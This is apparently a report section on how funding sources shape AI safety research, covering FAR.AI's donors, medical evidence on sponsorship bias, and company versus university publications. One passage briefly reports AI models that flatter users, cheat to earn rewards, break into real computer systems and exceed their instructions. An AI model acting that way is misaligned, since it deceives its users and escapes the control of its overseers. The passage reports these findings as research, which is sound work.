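Another reply is that firewalls separate donors from research. Coefficient's staff act as intermediaries between Moskovitz and the laboratories, and Tallinn's recommenders play a similar role. Moskovitz has also reportedly moved a large Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he would not profit personally from its growth. These arrangements remove the most obvious incentives. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares can give more when Anthropic does well, and foundation staff usually know what their main donor thinks.

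The most practical reply is that there isn't enough money from other sources. A laboratory that refused every donor with a past investment in Anthropic would have to turn down Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. It could still apply to governments, the Future of Life Institute and smaller foundations, but most laboratories would have to shrink drastically to rely on these alone. Research with a possible bias is usually better than no research, particularly if readers know who paid for it. This is a reason to take the money today, but laboratories should still look for other funders.

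### How diverse are FAR.AI's five funders?

The usual remedy for depending on a few donors is to find more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. FAR.AI argues that this range of funders helps it stay independent and survive changes in funding. It planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

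The announcement does not divide the total among the five. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies entries from Coefficient's grant database, lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, dated September 2025. If this grant is part of the total, and the total was, say, $32 million, Coefficient supplied about 90% of the total.

Economists have a simple way to measure this kind of concentration. Square each funder's share, add the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

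N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If FAR.AI had five equal funders, N would be 5. If one funder gave 90% and the other four gave 2.5% each, N would be about 1.2, and FAR.AI's income would be nearly as concentrated as if it had a single donor.

The smaller funders are also partly connected to one another. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn and Schmidt both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and both support FAR.AI through their own organisations. A laboratory that wants independent donors has to check where each donor's money comes from.

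FAR.AI has added at least one more donor, Founders Pledge, which gave it $500,000 in 2026, partly to develop tests of manipulation for the European AI Office. The gift would replace less than three weeks of funding from Coefficient's grant, which averages about $9.6 million a year.

A long grant also helps, because FAR.AI has to persuade Coefficient to renew its support once in three years instead of every year. If the donor does leave, reserves let the laboratory keep operating for a while. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year and gets 90% of it from one donor needs $9 million in reserve to continue unchanged for a year without that donor. With five equal donors, it would need only $2 million to cover the loss of one.

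Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses matching pledges to attract other donors, and one of its stated aims is to help grantees stay independent. Of the $919,000 it offered FAR.AI, $719,000 was a matching pledge, which FAR.AI can claim only if others donate too. Under a one-to-one match, each dollar from another donor brings FAR.AI two dollars, so donors have less reason to leave the cost to others. But the pledge would do little for FAR.AI's independence if the other donations came from Coefficient.

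Disclosure is easier than any of these remedies. Tallinn's fund publishes its grants, and Epoch AI lists its larger donations, so readers can judge whose money might have influenced a result. Refusing certain donations is harder. METR does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, a rule that will exclude a growing part of the available money once Anthropic's staff can donate their shares in 2027. METR has raised tens of millions of dollars under that rule, but a new laboratory without its reputation might struggle to do the same.

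## What studies show about funders and the research they pay for

Knowing who paid for a result is useful only if readers also know how much to discount it. Medical researchers have tried for decades to measure this, mainly by comparing drug trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others. The research on AI is much more limited. It shows what companies and universities write about, but not whether company funding changes researchers' findings.

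A funder can change the evidence at four stages. Suppose an AI company pays for research on whether its chatbot manipulates people. The company could steer the research toward a different question, such as how scammers use chatbots. It could choose a weak design, such as a single ten-minute conversation, when the concern is manipulation over months of use. The researchers could describe an ambiguous result more favorably than the data justify, and the company could leave an unwelcome result unpublished.

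Selective publication can mislead readers even when every study is honest. For example, researchers might test a chatbot 20 times and find that it looks safe in ten tests and dangerous in the other ten. If they publish nine of the reassuring results and three of the alarming ones, 75% of the published results are reassuring.

### Drugs that do better when their makers pay

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

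Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that matched their results. Yet they did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment. A reader who checks a sponsored study for the usual faults may therefore find none.

These figures show an association, but not that money caused it, because a company may pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work. Funders also choose which researchers to support, and that can produce a large gap without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers think a company's models are safe, 50 think they are dangerous, and all of them report what they already believe. The company funds 20 from the first group and five from the second, so 80% of the studies it pays for are favourable. The other 75 researchers include 30 who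 think the models are safe, so 40% of their studies are favourable. Sponsored studies are then twice as likely to favour the company, which is a wider gap than Cochrane found. A donor who fears AI and funds people with the same fear would produce the same gap in the opposite direction.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs under different funders. The drug company Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. With other funders, Effexor did better in one of three trials.

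The method subtracts the result for the comparison drug or placebo in each trial, so that a trial with unusually responsive patients doesn't flatter the sponsor. When the manufacturer of paroxetine was involved, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%. The estimated effect of sponsorship on this comparison is

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

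Oostrom found that across 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved. This is the best evidence here that a funder's interest changes reported results, although funders were not assigned at random and the trials come from one branch of medicine. Oostrom also found that companies chose to test more effective drugs and to compare them with weaker competitors, so a simpler comparison would have confused the effects of those choices with the effect of sponsorship.

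Companies can also choose a comparison that gives doctors little useful information. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the same company's products, or a different dose of the same drug. An AI developer could similarly compare a new model's safety only with that of its own previous model.

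### Mostly a matter of what gets published

Oostrom traced most of the effect to selective publication. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, and this pattern was weaker for other trials. Of 163 antidepressant trials that investigators had registered in advance, Oostrom's data contained results for only 23%, which suggests that readers can see about one trial in four. If the missing trials resembled the few unpublished ones that Oostrom could find, including them would remove about 90% of the sponsorship effect, though this rough estimate has wide margins of error.

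The design features Oostrom could observe, such as dosage, trial length and patients' ages, explained only about 4% of the effect, though the margin of error allows for as much as 45%. Other features, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients, aren't in the data.

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials whose investigators had not registered them before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect shrank afterwards, and it was smaller among registered trials. Registration may not explain the whole decline, because laws and habits on reporting results were changing at the same time. It is still the most promising remedy in this literature, because it lets outsiders count the studies that were never published.

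Other researchers have found weaker effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant difference between commercial and other funding overall. But where the funder was at high risk of having influenced the trial, the trials exaggerated the benefit of treatment by an average of 12%. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a larger project that gathered 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them found an exaggeration of about 10%. More than a third of the trials in that database reported no funding source.

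If direct influence matters more than money, readers of AI research should check the contract as well as the list of donors. Anthropic paid METR nothing, but on this evidence its power to veto METR's October review deserves more suspicion than the millions OpenAI gave the Alignment Project with no formal say over the findings.

Some researchers doubt that funding bias is a useful idea. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that industry influence is not a distinct form of bias. Oostrom's results partly support this view, because they point to selective publication, a familiar problem that any researcher can cause. But selective publication is also a mechanism for funding bias, and sponsors have a financial reason to use it.

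*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, against 80% of those with mixed funding. Sharing the cost might reduce a sponsor's influence on results, but this finding is another association, and companies may look for partners mainly when they are less sure that a product works.

### Which questions researchers ask

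A funder's influence over topics is harder to see than its influence over results, because a study that nobody starts leaves nothing to examine. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado describes a review in which she and her colleagues found 36 studies of this influence. Nineteen compared topics by funder and found that industry tended to favour products and activities that could be sold. Seven drew on companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields by promoting topics that supported a company's legal or political position. The remaining ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers generally knew of the risk.

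The topic comparisons show only an association, because a scientist who likes developing products may seek out a company. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but the companies whose documents researchers get to read are probably not typical.

Food research shows how hard it is to measure whether funders influence what scientists study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in one group of projects sponsored by food companies, 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. That looks like an attempt to direct attention away from food, but the percentages don't show what the same scientists would have studied without the money. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) compared long-term studies of diet and found no significant difference in topics between industry and other funders. Few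 of those studies disclosed any industry money, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

### Four million dollars for a change of subject

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the subject the NIH wanted. Because the budget separated the two groups, rather than the applicants' enthusiasm, this is fairly good evidence that the grants caused the change.

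Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. This estimate comes from a model of who chose to apply, so it is less direct evidence than the comparison of winners and losers.

In lecture slides, Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, gives the same idea as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in direction ÷ percentage change in expected funding ≈ 0.1

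A 10% increase in funding shifts a scientist's work by about 1%. Myers wrote in the 2019 article that the change fades after four to five years, but described it as persistent in the 2024 slides.

Scientists cared much more about whether a grant suited their existing work than about its size. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to the requested topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applications for scientists in the top percentile of similarity as for those at the 80th. Funders therefore probably change a field more by deciding which researchers can hire than by persuading researchers to switch topics.

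AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect than biologists, who would often need new equipment and technicians. Students are presumably cheaper still, which makes a programme such as MATS a powerful way to shape a field. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that the extra cost of paying scientists to change subject may be more than offset, because those who pursue targeted grants are more productive.

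### Patient money

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, a nonprofit, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them abandon a project that isn't working. If it drops a scientist, it keeps paying for two more years. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project the applicant described in advance.

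The comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists, according to MIT News, who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues weighted this group to resemble the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI support increased a scientist's publications by 39% and publications among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

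HHMI chose its scientists for their promise and gave them prestige and possibly more money, any of which could explain some of the effect. The scientists' additional flops are the best reason to think that the terms of the grant mattered too, because choosing rising stars would be unlikely to produce more flops by itself. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a programme for a narrow elite would work as well on a large scale.

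The lesson for AI safety is more about the terms of the grant than the funder's legal form, since a government or a foundation could adopt either HHMI's rules or the NIH's. If Ai2's main funder is replacing annual support with grants for specific proposals, it is moving towards the NIH model. FAR.AI's three-year grant is shorter than an HHMI appointment and no longer than a standard NIH grant.

### What AI companies publish

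Academics and companies did roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood's summary for MIT of *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). The study describes how companies have since taken the lead. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* attributes the change to companies' greater access to data, computing power and skilled people. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that by 2023 companies were carrying out almost all of the largest training runs, and that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others.

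The most useful comparison for safety research is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

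By this count, the companies produced 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety, 16% compared with 12%.

Company safety research focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that appear once people use a model, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The table shows their counts per 1,000 papers to adjust for the universities' larger output.

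| Subject of the search | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 16 | 8 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote on misinformation about a third as often as universities did, and on errors twice as often. Paying customers notice errors, so this fits the idea that commercial motives affect the choice of topic. But the two groups hardly differ on persuasion, audits and copyright, so company money isn't the only cause of the neglect of those subjects. University researchers can't easily study how a chatbot affects its users over several months, because the companies hold the conversation records.

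The study shows only an association. Strauss and colleagues attribute it to commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises existential risk, but they don't test either explanation. People who want to work on alignment have good reasons to join a company that has frontier models, and people who study bias can do much of their work at a university, so research topics at companies and universities would differ even if no employer steered anyone. The study also leaves out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, and some companies discuss persuasion there. Its sample includes no nonprofit laboratories, so it can't show whether bodies such as METR or Redwood Research cover what companies neglect.

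Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The company may have been withholding results from competitors, or its researchers may have been busy with Gemini, its commercial model. The data end in March 2025, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave now.

### Honest companies and biased charities

Company laboratories have produced some of the central results in AI safety. OpenAI's work on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations. The comparison omits them because of a gap in the data, so it understates OpenAI's lead. Anthropic developed a way to train a model on feedback from another AI system instead of relying only on people. Both methods also improved the companies' products, so one would expect a profit-seeking company to fund this kind of safety research.

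Research that embarrasses the company publishing it is stronger counter-evidence, because it shows that companies don't suppress everything. Anthropic has published work on models that flatter their users and models that cheat to earn rewards, and in 2026 it disclosed that its own models had broken into real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions. But outsiders don't know the total number of failures, so they can't calculate what share companies disclose. METR also found that Anthropic's public estimate of AI's effect on its research sounded firmer than its private one, which suggests that the wording of a conclusion can shift even in a company that reports a good deal.

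Nonprofits have biases too. The founders, staff and donors of a charity that studies catastrophic risk mostly joined because they already believed the risk was serious. Oostrom points out that academics who run drug trials may want striking results, but this ambition doesn't favour either drug. In AI safety, it usually favours finding a danger, because that gets a researcher more attention than failing to find one.

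The comparison by Strauss and colleagues was itself funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It argues that the field should give outside researchers more data and focus more on harms in everyday use. Nothing suggests that the foundations influenced the findings. They may just have chosen researchers whose concerns they shared, as most funders do.

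### A lottery for funders

The clearest test for AI safety would copy Oostrom's comparison and add a lottery. A pooled fund would choose projects that each test whether a particular model has a particular fault, then draw lots to decide whether the model's developer or an unconnected donor paid for each one. The researchers would know who was paying, register their methods in advance and publish every result. Because their earlier beliefs could not determine who funded them, a consistent difference between the two groups' results would be caused by who paid.

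The test would have to be large. Suppose 50% of independently funded projects favour the developer, and company money raises this to 67%, as Cochrane's ratio would imply. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of projects in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.67 × 0.33) / (0.67 − 0.50)² ≈ 128.

That makes 256 projects, more than four times as many as the Alignment Project has funded. Researchers who refuse company money on principle, as METR does, would also stay out, so the result might not apply to them.

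A lottery with fixed questions can't show how money affects the choice of topic. To study that, the Alignment Project could let researchers follow the applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost, much as Myers did with the NIH. The project received more than 800 applications, so there should be plenty of near misses. Comparing what the two groups were studying five years later would show whether the grants had changed what people studied or had just helped them do what they already planned.

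Nobody can do the equivalent of Oostrom's study for AI safety research with existing records. Psychiatric trials mostly measure depression on one standard scale, but AI safety researchers have no agreed measure of whether a model would try to escape control. Two teams with different funders seldom test the same unreleased model for the same fault, because the developer decides who gets access. Donors with no ties to AI developers are also hard to find, because several of the largest donors have invested in Anthropic.

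The most basic gap is the lack of a register of tests. Without one, nobody can count the tests that companies and nonprofits ran but never published. Medical journals could insist on registration because drug companies wanted to publish in them. AI companies can publish on their own websites, so the pressure to register would have to come from others whose approval they need, such as a regulator or a large customer.
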